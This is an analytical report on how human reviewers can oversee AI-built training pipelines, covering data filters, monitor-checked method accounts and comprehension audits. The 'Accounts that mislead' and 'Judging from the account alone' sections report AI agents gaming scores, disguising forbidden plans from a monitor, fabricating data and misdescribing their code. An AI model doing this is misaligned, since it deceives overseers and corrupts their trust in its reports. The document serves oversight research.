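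Other learned filters have gained more. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on different selections of web text that hand-written rules had already cleaned. Random selection gave an average score of 51.6% on nine tests. FineWeb-Edu, a network that rates how educational a page is, raised this to 54.2%. DCLM-fasttext, a simpler classifier that looks for text resembling a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, reached 55.1%.

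These gains do not carry over to every collection. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) adapted the DCLM classifier to a corpus that NVIDIA had already curated. At all five model sizes, models trained on the classifier's selections predicted held-out text worse than models trained on random samples. A developer who wants to use a learned filter should have to show that it helps on the collection being filtered.

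### What a reviewer can check in a learned filter

People can read the code that trained the scorer, but not the scorer's 50 million parameters. The choice of held-out text, called the target, matters most because the scorer learns to favor whatever helps a model predict that text. When Calian and colleagues used conversations curated by people as the target, the scorer gave much more weight to forums, Quora and podcasts. They warn that a biased target would make the scorer amplify the bias, and that someone could choose a target maliciously. They say developers should audit both the target and the resulting data before releasing it. If the predecessor picks the target, a person should read a sample of it and approve it separately.

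Reviewers can also plant documents with known defects. Calian and colleagues replaced from 0 to 100% of the tokens in some documents with random ones, and the scorer learned to give noisier documents less weight. Du, Li and Yang (2026), in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, mixed unsafe examples with math problems. When they used the loss function from an earlier selection method, most of their scorer's weights fell toward zero, and the scorer got worse at telling the two kinds apart during training. They also argue that this loss favors easily learned features, so the scorer may rely on a shortcut that fails on other data. Planted documents can expose such a failure, but only for defects that a reviewer thinks to plant.

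Du and colleagues' own method is somewhat easier to review. They train one model on the training data alone and another on the training data plus the target. Each document's label is how much better the second model predicts it than the first, and the scorer learns to reproduce those labels. A reviewer can at least compare a document's score with its label, which has a plain meaning. Du and colleagues also note that Calian and colleagues trained a separate scorer for each dataset and did not report success on unseen datasets. A scorer should therefore be approved only for sources it has been tested on.

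### Options between stated rules and an unrestricted scorer

A developer can replace the scorer with a few named features. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They measured how much of each combination the learned filters had selected, then chose pages at random in those proportions. This kept 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain but only 35% of the gain from DCLM-fasttext, which apparently depends more on differences between pages of the same kind. A mixture of topics and formats that they optimized directly scored 54.6%, slightly better than FineWeb-Edu. A network assigns these labels too, but anyone can check whether a page is a tutorial by looking at it. *Meta-rater* (2025) similarly learns one weight for each of several named quality scores, so a reviewer has only a few numbers to examine.

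An agent can also write the named-feature rule. AI agents in Meng and colleagues' experiments wrote 1,200 short selection programs. One of the two winning programs fills a third of the budget at random. For the rest, it compares documents three at a time, with some added noise, and selects for varied wording, predictable text and typical length. The other also raises a document's score if its neighbors in the file score well. A reviewer could spot this oddity in a few minutes and ask about it. The gains were small. The first program reduced prediction error by about 0.1% compared with random sampling on the smallest model, and there was no improvement at 1.3 billion parameters. In a separate test, programs that used only length and variety of wording did as well as programs that used all eight available features.

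A rule could also cap how far the scorer may move the mixture from a stated baseline. A filter that discards a share *d* of the text can multiply any category's share by at most 1/(1 − *d*). This maximum is 1.1 at the 10% discard that worked best on C4, and 4 at the 75% discard that worked best on the Pile. A cap of 2 would have changed nothing on C4 but ruled out the best setting on the Pile. Small categories could still vanish, so the rule also needs a floor. Filling a third of the budget at random, as in Meng and colleagues' program, guarantees each category roughly a third of its original share. Wettig and colleagues limited any topic or format to 6.5 times its original share and still gained three points. They warn that their predictions of the best mixture are sensitive to noise because they rest on relatively few small training runs. A limit also reduces the damage from a bad prediction.

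Publishing samples from each score band keeps the whole capability gain because it doesn't change which documents are selected. Calian and colleagues printed sample texts with their scores. Low-scoring documents included garbled encodings, scanning errors and private security keys, which few people would want to keep. They also included text in languages other than English, and somebody should decide deliberately whether to exclude it. Reading 100 random documents per band gives a reviewer a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of anything that makes up 3% of the band. For ten bands, this takes about 17 hours at a minute per document. Someone other than the predecessor should draw the sample.

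One reason to prefer named features where they work is that they are more useful for research. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that a ranking of documents serves only the run it was made for, while researchers can test an explained property of the data on other collections and models. A company could make the named-feature version the default and allow a neural scorer only if it beats that version by a set margin in a trial run. With a margin of one point, the company would refuse FineWeb-Edu, which beat its topic-and-format imitation by 0.4 points. It would allow DCLM-fasttext, which beat its own imitation by 2.3 points, subject to a cap and published samples.

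## Written accounts checked against the code

A comment like "best of five values tried" helps a reviewer only if it is true and still describes the code that will run. An ordinary codebase doesn't guarantee either, because an engineer can change a number and leave the old comment above it, and an AI can write a convincing reason for a value it picked by chance. A company can make documentation binding by requiring it before the run, checking it against the code, and canceling approval if anyone edits the code afterward. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied all three rules to AI agents that devised 1,601 training methods.

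### An account frozen before the result

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to fix ten alignment failures in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing a leaderboard and building on one another's code. Each method was a small training pipeline, a program that built training data and used it to adjust a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters in about 30 minutes.

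Before training, the agent had to write a "mini-paper" about the method, without results. It had to explain why the failure occurs and why the method should fix it, cite at least five earlier works, give the loss as an equation, and describe the data and settings. It also had to declare any other models it used and confirm that it used no benchmark data.

The system stored this account under a permanent identifier and later posted the same text beside the score, so the agent could not rewrite its reasons to fit the result. One monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden data, such as benchmark questions or answers written by a stronger model. Another compared the account with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or the account left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. Approval covered only the exact code that the monitors had read,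 so an agent that edited its code had to apply again. The scoring program would not score a model without approval.

One of these accounts describes a method against sycophancy. The model answers a question, and a template pushes back ("Are you sure?"). The model then writes two replies, one standing by its answer and one giving in. Training makes the first reply more likely relative to the second. For each pair, the loss is

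loss = −log σ(β(*h* − *c*))

Here *h* is the change in the log-probability of the reply that holds firm since training began, and *c* is the same change for the reply that concedes. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. Both changes start at zero, so the loss starts at 0.69. If training raises *h* to 5 and lowers *c* to −5, the loss falls to 0.31.

If the agent swapped *h* and *c* by mistake, the code would still run without errors, but it would train the model to give in more often. A reader with the written account could see that the code is wrong, rather than having to guess from the code alone which reply the agent meant to favor.

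The accounts still had gaps. The best method against deception mixes six kinds of training examples, but the agent's account of it describes the number of each kind, and how often to repeat some of them, only as "fixed constants given in the submission". A reader would have to look these up in the code, although the monitor was supposed to reject accounts that omit such details. Chen and colleagues also searched the text of all 1,601 accounts for the size of the training set and found it in 1,449. The other 152 either omitted it or gave it in a form that the search missed. For a large pipeline, a rule could require software to copy every setting from the code into the account, so the author would only have to write the reasons.

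### What the agents achieved under these rules

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 60% of one gap and 15% of the other would score √(0.60 × 0.15), or 30%. A method that left any benchmark unimproved would score zero.

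According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap by this measure, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large. The effect on general ability is less certain. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the capability check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

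For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the agents saw their scores and tried again, while the humans submitted each idea only once. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, but it does show that agents can find competitive methods while documenting every attempt.

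Claude Sonnet 5 rated the complexity of each method's written account from 1 to 100, and for all ten failures the ratings rose during the search. More complex methods also scored higher overall, but mostly because both complexity and scores rose as the search went on. Among methods from the same stage, the link weakened or reversed. This suggests that a company with a simplicity rule could often take the simpler of two proposals made at about the same time and lose little. But nobody tested such a rule here, and the ratings are based on the accounts, which may make messy code look tidy.

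### A Claude model trains a stronger one

In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of a successor, Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of capability. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions to fix all ten failures at once. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on an audit in which another AI tries to provoke bad behavior over several turns of conversation. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

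This does not fully demonstrate an AI aligning its successor. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, and people had set the training method in advance. The early Opus version had already had some training on alignment-related examples. The 65% is the best result from those 50-odd attempts and covers only the ten failures. It was measured on the same audit whose results Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

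The size of the dataset may matter more to a reviewer than the score. At a minute per example, one person could read all 2,400 examples in 40 hours. Tülu 3, an openly documented set of training recipes, used roughly 300,000 pairs of responses for the comparable stage, which would take 5,000 hours at the same rate. A company could reasonably require reviewers to read a small dataset in full, and let them read only a sample when the developer shows that a larger dataset works better.

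### What the accounts cost is unknown

Chen and colleagues reran the search on sycophancy with parts of the setup removed. With the full setup, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap. Without the shared forum and leaderboard, they closed 17.1%. Without internet access or a literature review, they closed 20.7%, and with a stored review but no internet, they closed 29.4%.

None of these runs removed the written accounts or the monitors, so they can't show how much either one reduced capability. They do show that the effect would be hard to measure, because each condition had a single run, and repeated runs of one condition differed by more than the gaps between conditions. If the accounts had lowered the score by six points, a single run without them probably would not have revealed it.

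The schedule puts a loose limit on the time spent writing the accounts and getting them approved. Five agents working for 48 hours put in at most 240 hours, or 1.6 hours for each of the roughly 150 methods. Training took up to half an hour of that. The remaining hour or so also had to cover reading, coding and scoring.

### Accounts that mislead

After the runs, another monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

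The disguised plans show that a written account can match the code and still mislead. One agent wanted to put a wrong belief into its training prompts, just as a sycophancy benchmark does. It reasoned that "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. An account of that method could correctly describe how the code varies the prompts but misstate where the idea came from. A reviewer could discover that only by comparing the prompts with the benchmark or by reading the agent's reasoning.

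The monitor had access to that reasoning, and Opus 4.8 tends to mention its misbehavior there. Anthropic warns that future models might not. The 2.4% also includes only what the monitor caught.

Other AI systems write inaccurate accounts with no sign of a plan to deceive. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared papers by AI agents with the experiments the agents had run. The work departed from the plan or the paper in 17.9% of cases for Claude Code, 20.5% for Codex and 33.3% for Kimi Code. One agent in *ScientistOne* (2026) described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the submitted code was a fixed routing rule that never called a language model.

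### Judging from the account alone

An AI's account of the code it wrote therefore needs to be checked, and reading the account more carefully is a poor way to do that. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two systems that run experiments and write papers about them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a classification task and made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so no honest method should have scored much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs, after replacing the supplied data with a subset or with data it made up. Its papers sometimes failed to mention such changes. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

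Luo and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for four kinds of flaw in projects by these systems. For each flaw, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. It judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, the code and the logs of what the system had done.

| Flaw | Correct, paper alone | Correct, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
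| Letting test data leak into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing the measure of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the luckiest result | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the model did about as well as chance, catching 47% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagging 44.3% of the sound ones. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 30%. The researchers had planted some of the flaws by hand, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. They also supplied the logs and code together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. A newer model would probably do better with either set of evidence, but no model can find information that the paper leaves out. A legibility requirement should give reviewers the logs of the predecessor's work along with the account and the code.

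Omissions are hard to spot even when a reviewer has both the account and the code. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches between research papers, mostly about AI, and their code. The best of 22 language models found only 46.7% of them. Models did worst when the paper never mentioned an important step in the code, the same kind of omission that Chen and colleagues' monitor had to catch. They also did worse as the paper and code got longer, which is a bad sign for large pipelines.

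A model that checks a paper against its code by looking for each described step can easily miss code that the paper doesn't describe. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, had some agents work from the paper to the code and others from the code to the paper. With GPT-5.4, this raised the share of mismatches found from 58.7% to 80.4%, and about 94% of the reported mismatches were real. The largest gain was on steps missing from the paper. A company should require the check in both directions, so that someone has to match every important part of the code to the written account.

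Ordinary software can handle the simplest comparisons. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), an audit checked that every function named in a report existed in the code and that the reported settings matched the real ones. Such a check would catch a misreported learning rate, but it could not show whether the stated reason for that rate is true.

### Registering the choice as well as the method

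Some reasons in an account concern earlier experiments. The data recipe in the previous section gave the predecessor's problems a weight of 14%, with the reason "best of 7, 14 and 21% on a 1B model". A reviewer can confirm that 14% scored best of the three, but the predecessor might have tried 12 weights and several benchmarks and reported only the most favorable comparison.

Luo and colleagues found that automated systems are prone to this kind of selection. They gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate experiments and swapped the test results so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The system chose that candidate 49% of the time, but never chose it when the results were in their original order.

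In studies of people, researchers guard against such choices by preregistration, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues for extending the practice to studies of how AI agents behave. It would suit pipeline choices too. Before testing mixture weights, the predecessor would record which weights it will try, on what size of model, with how many seeds, and which score it will use to pick the winner. With a register of every attempt, reviewers could also see whether the winner was the best of three or of 150.

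Software can enforce the plan. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command that starts an experiment runs only if the plan matches the saved version byte for byte. The researchers recorded any departure from the plan in a log that allowed additions but no deletions. When one part of the study kept failing, they wrote down before the fifth attempt that another failure would count as missing data. It failed again, and they reported the data as missing. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) adds automated tests that confirm each experimental version differs from the baseline only in the setting under study. A company could use the same kind of test to show that a new pipeline differs from the last approved one only where the written account describes a change.

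### What an approval has to cover

Tying approval to exact code is technically easy. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing a single character of the file changes the string. The launch program can recompute the hashes and stop if they differ from those recorded in the approval.

Deciding which files to include is harder. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, describes how an agent might quietly edit the second step of an analysis after a researcher has verified it, leaving the result of the eighth step out of date. In a training pipeline, an agent could edit a data filter after people had approved the mixture that depends on it. An approval that covered only the training script would miss this. A fuller record might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

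```yaml
run:        successor_pretraining_3
account:    accounts/pretraining_3.md      # hash c09d...
code:       whole repository               # hash 4e1b...
settings:   settings/pretraining_3.yaml    # hash a835...
libraries:  exact versions of all packages # hash 1b52...
data:       list of every file, with hashes # hash 77af...
```

The last line is possible only if the data exists before the approval. In 74% of the methods in the study by Chen and colleagues, the model being trained wrote some of its own examples, so the monitors approved a program whose output nobody had seen. That is tolerable for a 30-minute experiment on a small model. For a frontier run, the company should generate the synthetic data first, let people inspect a sample, and then approve the finished files.

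Barnes also proposes a "supervision log" that records every file change made by a person or an AI, and when it was made. The log would be part of a proposed six-level scale for rating how well researchers controlled and recorded an AI's work. The scale has not been tested, and even its top level does not certify that a result is correct. But the log would record changes that people make by hand during a long run, which prompts and agent records would not show.

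Some of those changes will be urgent. If the loss jumps on the twentieth day of training, engineers may not want to wait for a full review before lowering the learning rate. The account can include a rule for this in advance, such as letting the engineer on duty halve the rate once and restart from the last saved version. Any other edit should suspend the approval until someone has reviewed the new code and a dated amendment to the account. The original text should stay in place so that later readers can see which reasons the authors gave before the run and which they added after the first results.

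## Testing whether the reviewers understand the pipeline

A matching hash shows that the code about to run is the code somebody approved, but not that they read it. An engineer can approve a clear, well-documented pipeline after skimming two files. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of people who develop software with AI, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 99% said they had accepted code that turned out to have a subtle bug. Roughly one in ten respondents with up to seven years of experience said they read every line, compared with about half of those with eight years or more.

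*The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that when AI writes code, companies can no longer assume that the code's author understands it, so they need to measure understanding directly.

### How well people understand code they didn't write

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 52 professional and freelance programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution, while the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

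The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time. The gap was largest on debugging questions, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors (a median of three, against one for those with it) and had to work out the causes themselves. It was smallest on questions about reading code, which is most of what a reviewer does, so the effect on reviewers may be smaller than the overall gap.

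Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. The two who had it write the code and then asked it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, but the scores suggest that someone can understand AI-written code if they make the effort.

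In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe and tested them on their own programs. Some students used an agent that edited the files, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users produced more accurate programs but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about them. Among the agent's users, those who approved changes file by file scored 78%, and those who let changes through automatically scored 62%. The students who approved changes file by file already knew more about web programming, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

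In an exploratory analysis of the 27 agent users, those whose code had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments understood it better. This complicates the case for documentation rules, so a company should ask for the reason behind each choice and discourage comments that only restate the code.

### A minimum level of understanding

*Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge et al., 2026) proposes a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least understanding a person in a given role needs for their oversight to be real. To meet it, the person must be able to find errors in a plausible output, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognize when to stop and escalate. Strength in one of these abilities does not make up for weakness in another, so a reviewer should have to pass a separate test of each.

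Lin and colleagues suggest testing software engineers without AI help, for example by asking them to diagnose planted bugs, explain which conditions must always hold, and trace the cause of a past incident. They expect oversight to fail abruptly, because AI help hides missing knowledge until something breaks. This is plausible, but they do not measure it or give a number for the threshold at which oversight would fail.

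Whoever writes a legibility requirement therefore has to choose the pass mark. One way to set it is to test engineers on a pipeline that people wrote and reviewed carefully, and require reviewers of an AI-built pipeline to score at least as high. If the reviewers can't, Lin and colleagues would have the company redesign the work, narrow the human role or give the responsibility to someone who can carry it. Under a legibility requirement, the company would usually have to simplify the pipeline.

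A reviewer's pass on the test should also expire. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI wears down the skills needed to oversee it.

### The comprehension audit

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea of a threshold into a comprehension audit that can stop a release. In this audit, which is the oral examination mentioned earlier, auditors question the people who directed the work and accepted its results, no matter how much of it AI did.

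The auditors first choose a contribution, meaning a unit of work with its own purpose, such as a change to a data recipe. A contribution may include many pull requests or hundreds of simultaneous agent runs. The auditors do a fixed number of audits, choosing some contributions at random and others for their importance or because of warning signs, such as a team merging far more code with fewer review comments per line.

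They then study the code, design documents and experiment records without telling the team. They may use AI to prepare, but must understand the work well enough to ask questions and judge the answers themselves. If they already see good evidence of understanding, or the risk is low, they can skip the meeting and write down why, unless the contribution was drawn at random.

The team learns of the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting, which must take place too soon for anyone who didn't already understand the work to learn it. Bodkin and colleagues do not specify the exact notice period. The company chooses who attends, but the auditors can call in others who played a material part. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold until it does.

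The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Attendees may use an AI assistant to find and display files, but not to analyze them or produce answers. They must also disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work. The required depth depends on the subject, as in these examples based on the invented data recipe described earlier:

| Required depth | Subjects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behavior of the code, and how the work was done | Why must three of five solutions agree? |
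| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | How did the 7% and 21% weights compare with 14%? |
| Limited | Inner workings of the model and root causes of its behavior | Nothing beyond what the field knows |

Nobody has to know everything, but at least one attendee must be able to answer on each important point.

A fictional example from Bodkin and colleagues illustrates why follow-up questions matter. A team has built software that tests many training configurations and automatically promotes the best model. The team lead explains the design well and says that the ranking excludes runs that stop early. When asked to show where the code does this, a colleague finds that it instead fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore beat a finished one on tests it never took, and nobody present knows whether this has happened. The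 team fails the test of understanding, although a person had reviewed every pull request.

The auditors give one of three grades:

- **Pass:** the team shows adequate understanding of everything examined, perhaps with small gaps.
- **Conditional pass:** the team has a gap in a noncritical part, or has lost knowledge because someone left. A manager must fix it by a deadline.
- **Failure:** the team lacks important knowledge of a central part. One critical gap is enough.

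A team can pass despite a wrong judgment if it understands what it did. In a second fictional example, an engineer cannot justify discarding an odd benchmark result but knows its possible causes and sees the weakness in that decision when questioned. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous.

After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. An executive is responsible for the fix. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. For a training pipeline, the audit should come before the training run, because pausing a release afterward can't keep a flaw out of the weights.

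### How many random audits are enough

Suppose that a share *f* of contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors choose *n* of them at random. Each has a probability of 1 − *f* of passing, so all *n* pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For this to be at least *d*, the number of audits must satisfy

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *f*)

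with the result rounded up. If 10% of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 90% chance of finding one, the formula gives ln(0.10) / ln(0.90) = 21.85, or 22 audits. For a 25% failure rate and a 99% chance, it gives ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) = 16.01. That rounds up to 17, because 16 audits fall just short of 99%. Bodkin and colleagues give these and other cases:

| Failure rate | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
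|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent among the audited contributions. Suppose four teams produce equal amounts of work and one of them understands none of its own. If the auditors draw 17 contributions at random from the full list, they will find a failure about 99% of the time. But if they pick two teams at random and do all 17 audits there, they have a 50% chance of missing the bad team.

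The failure rate in the formula is the share of contributions that would fail the audit, which may be lower than the share that nobody understands. If 10% of contributions have a serious gap and an audit detects 80% of such gaps, only 8% would fail. It would then take 28 audits to have a 90% chance of finding at least one gap.

Random audits can reveal a general loss of understanding, but they can easily miss one badly understood pipeline. A company should therefore audit every pipeline used for a major run and choose modules within it at random. At 15 minutes per module, questions about 22 modules would take four 90-minute meetings.

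### Two cheaper tests

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours each. A company could run two smaller tests more often.

One test is to ask a reviewer to predict the effect of a change before anyone runs it. In the invented recipe, a filter drops a problem if fewer than three of five solutions agree. The examiner asks what would happen if only two had to agree. A reviewer who understands the recipe will say that more hard problems would survive, and that the successor would see each problem fewer times because the source's 14% weight stays fixed. If the surviving text grows from 140 billion to 200 billion tokens, the number of passes falls from 2.0 to 1.4. The examiner can then run the changed filter to check the prediction.

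If each question has three possible answers (up, down or no change), a reviewer who guesses has only about a 2% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right. A bigger problem is that reviewers could answer correctly from general experience, without understanding the pipeline. Balepur and colleagues asked their students how the website would change if a piece of its code changed, and this was the only one of four question types on which the agent's users did not do worse. Perhaps they understood that much, or perhaps the answers were obvious to anyone who knows web pages. To screen out obvious questions, a company can try them on an engineer who has never seen the pipeline and discard any the engineer gets right. The questions should also be about the pipeline's own behavior, not the successor's.

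The other test is to plant known errors in a copy of the code and count how many the reviewer finds. The errors are harmless as long as the launch program runs only the approved version. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) gives some idea of the detection rates to expect. In the study, 35 students, academics and developers each wrote one short Java method themselves and produced another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted four errors in each of these methods, such as reversed conditions and off-by-one numbers, and five in a third method that the participant had never seen.

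| Code | Planted errors found | Share of markings that were wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2.4% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with AI help | 80.0% | 3.4% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 12.7% | 4 min 8 s |

The last row is usually the closest match for a person reviewing an AI-built pipeline. Reviewers are likely to find a smaller share of the errors in practice, because these participants had only one method to check and knew that it contained errors. Two reviewers who each found 67% of the errors would together find 89% if their misses were independent, but they will probably miss some of the same hard errors.

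The count also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If a reviewer finds two-thirds of the planted errors and six real ones, there were probably about nine real ones, so about three are left. This works only if planted and real errors are equally hard to find. A reversed condition is probably easier to spot than a filter that works as its author intended but shouldn't work that way. Small tests are also imprecise. A reviewer who finds 13 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 41% to 85%.

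Asking reviewers how well they understand the code is easier still, but their answers are a weak substitute for a test. In the Java experiment, 18 of 33 participants rated their understanding of the two methods they had produced as equal, though on average they found fewer errors in the one made with AI. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title about a related task, judging AI-written statements of what should be true after a function runs.

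A company should give both tests to the people who approved the pipeline and to a competent engineer who has had only the stated reading time. The pipeline is probably not legible if only the approvers pass, because understanding it depends on knowledge that isn't written down. If only the engineer passes, the code is readable but the approvers haven't read it properly.

### Objections to the audit

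People could cram for an audit. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unannounced topics and follow-up questions to expose rehearsed answers. They also want auditors to look for evidence that the team understood the work when it was done. Cramming matters less if the audit comes before the run, since a reviewer who learns the whole pipeline just before the audit has still met the requirement. Secret use of AI is a more serious problem. In the first pilot for the Trio trial, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did so despite stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform that let them check screen recordings. Audits should take place in person or on monitored computers for the same reason.

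Auditors may be reluctant to fail a team. Internal auditors answer to managers who want to release on time, and external ones may depend on the company for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues propose rotating auditors, a board to oversee them and, ideally, a legal mandate under which the company can't choose its own auditor. Without a mandate, this objection is hard to answer, because there are few leading AI companies and an auditor who loses one client may have no other. Planted errors help a little, because an auditor has less room to be generous when counting how many were caught than when judging whether a gap is "significant".

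The audit could also scapegoat engineers whose managers gave them more AI-written code than anyone could read. Under the proposal, a failure cannot lead to discipline or affect performance reviews, and the whole team shares responsibility for understanding the work. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that responsibility should follow control, so whoever sets an impossible workload should answer for the result. These rules are sensible, but colleagues will still know whose answers delayed a release. The company should record how much reading time it allowed, so auditors can tell when engineers had too little.

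The most serious weakness is that no frontier company has tried the audit, and Bodkin and colleagues call their own grading rules immature. They propose a three-month pilot with no binding consequences, in which two external auditors would conduct at least 22 audits. Company staff would spend about 150 hours on it, not counting onboarding the auditors and giving them access. One target is for the two auditors to agree on at least 90% of their ratings when they grade separately. That target is weaker than it looks, because two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree about 90% of the time.

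A pilot that found no gaps would also be ambiguous, as Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge. Either the staff understood their work, or the audit couldn't detect that they didn't. The company could reduce the ambiguity by adding some audits in which the attendees had spent only an hour with the code, without telling the auditors which ones. If those attendees passed as often as the people who did the work, the audit would not be measuring understanding.

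## How much capability the requirement costs

Under a legibility requirement, engineers spend weeks reading code, and the predecessor has to rewrite or abandon working code that nobody can follow. The capability loss is whatever performance, compute or time the company loses as a result. Nobody has measured this loss for a whole training pipeline, so whoever sets a requirement has to estimate it piece by piece.

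### Four parts of the cost

The successor may be worse, for example because the company has to replace a learned data filter with a simpler rule that selects less useful text.

Plain code may also run more slowly than optimized code, even when it does the same arithmetic. The company then has to pay for more hours on its chips or train on less data.

Some good recipes may never be tried. If the rules exclude recipes that take pages to explain, the predecessor will run its experiments on others, and nobody will learn how the excluded ones would have scored.

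The rest of the capability loss comes from delay, because the training run can't proceed until people or AI systems have written the documentation and people have read it.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) divides the cost of making an AI system behave as intended into three taxes. The performance tax is the drop in the finished model's ability, the development tax is the money and effort spent, and the time-to-deployment tax is the delay. Leike proposed measuring the performance tax as the extra compute the model needs in use to regain its old score. If regaining that score means producing two answers to every question and picking the better one, the tax is 100%.

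In these terms, a worse successor is a performance tax, slower hardware adds to the development tax, and reading the pipeline adds both effort and delay. The terms don't cover recipes that are never tried. Leike compared an aligned model with an unaligned one that already exists, but under a legibility requirement the unrestricted pipeline may never exist. Extra compute in use is also an awkward unit for a pipeline, because its main expense is a single training run. A better unit is the compute-equivalent cost, the extra training compute a legible pipeline needs to match the score of an unrestricted one.

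### The missing experiment

To measure the cost directly, a company would give the same AI the same task and the same compute, with and without the requirement:

1. Choose a training task with a fixed score, such as the loss a small language model reaches.
2. Run the AI many times in each condition. In the restricted condition, apply the code limits and let human readers refuse changes.
3. Retrain each winning pipeline with several new seeds, and again at a larger size.
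4. Give the legible pipelines more compute in steps until they match the unrestricted ones. The extra compute is the compute-equivalent cost.

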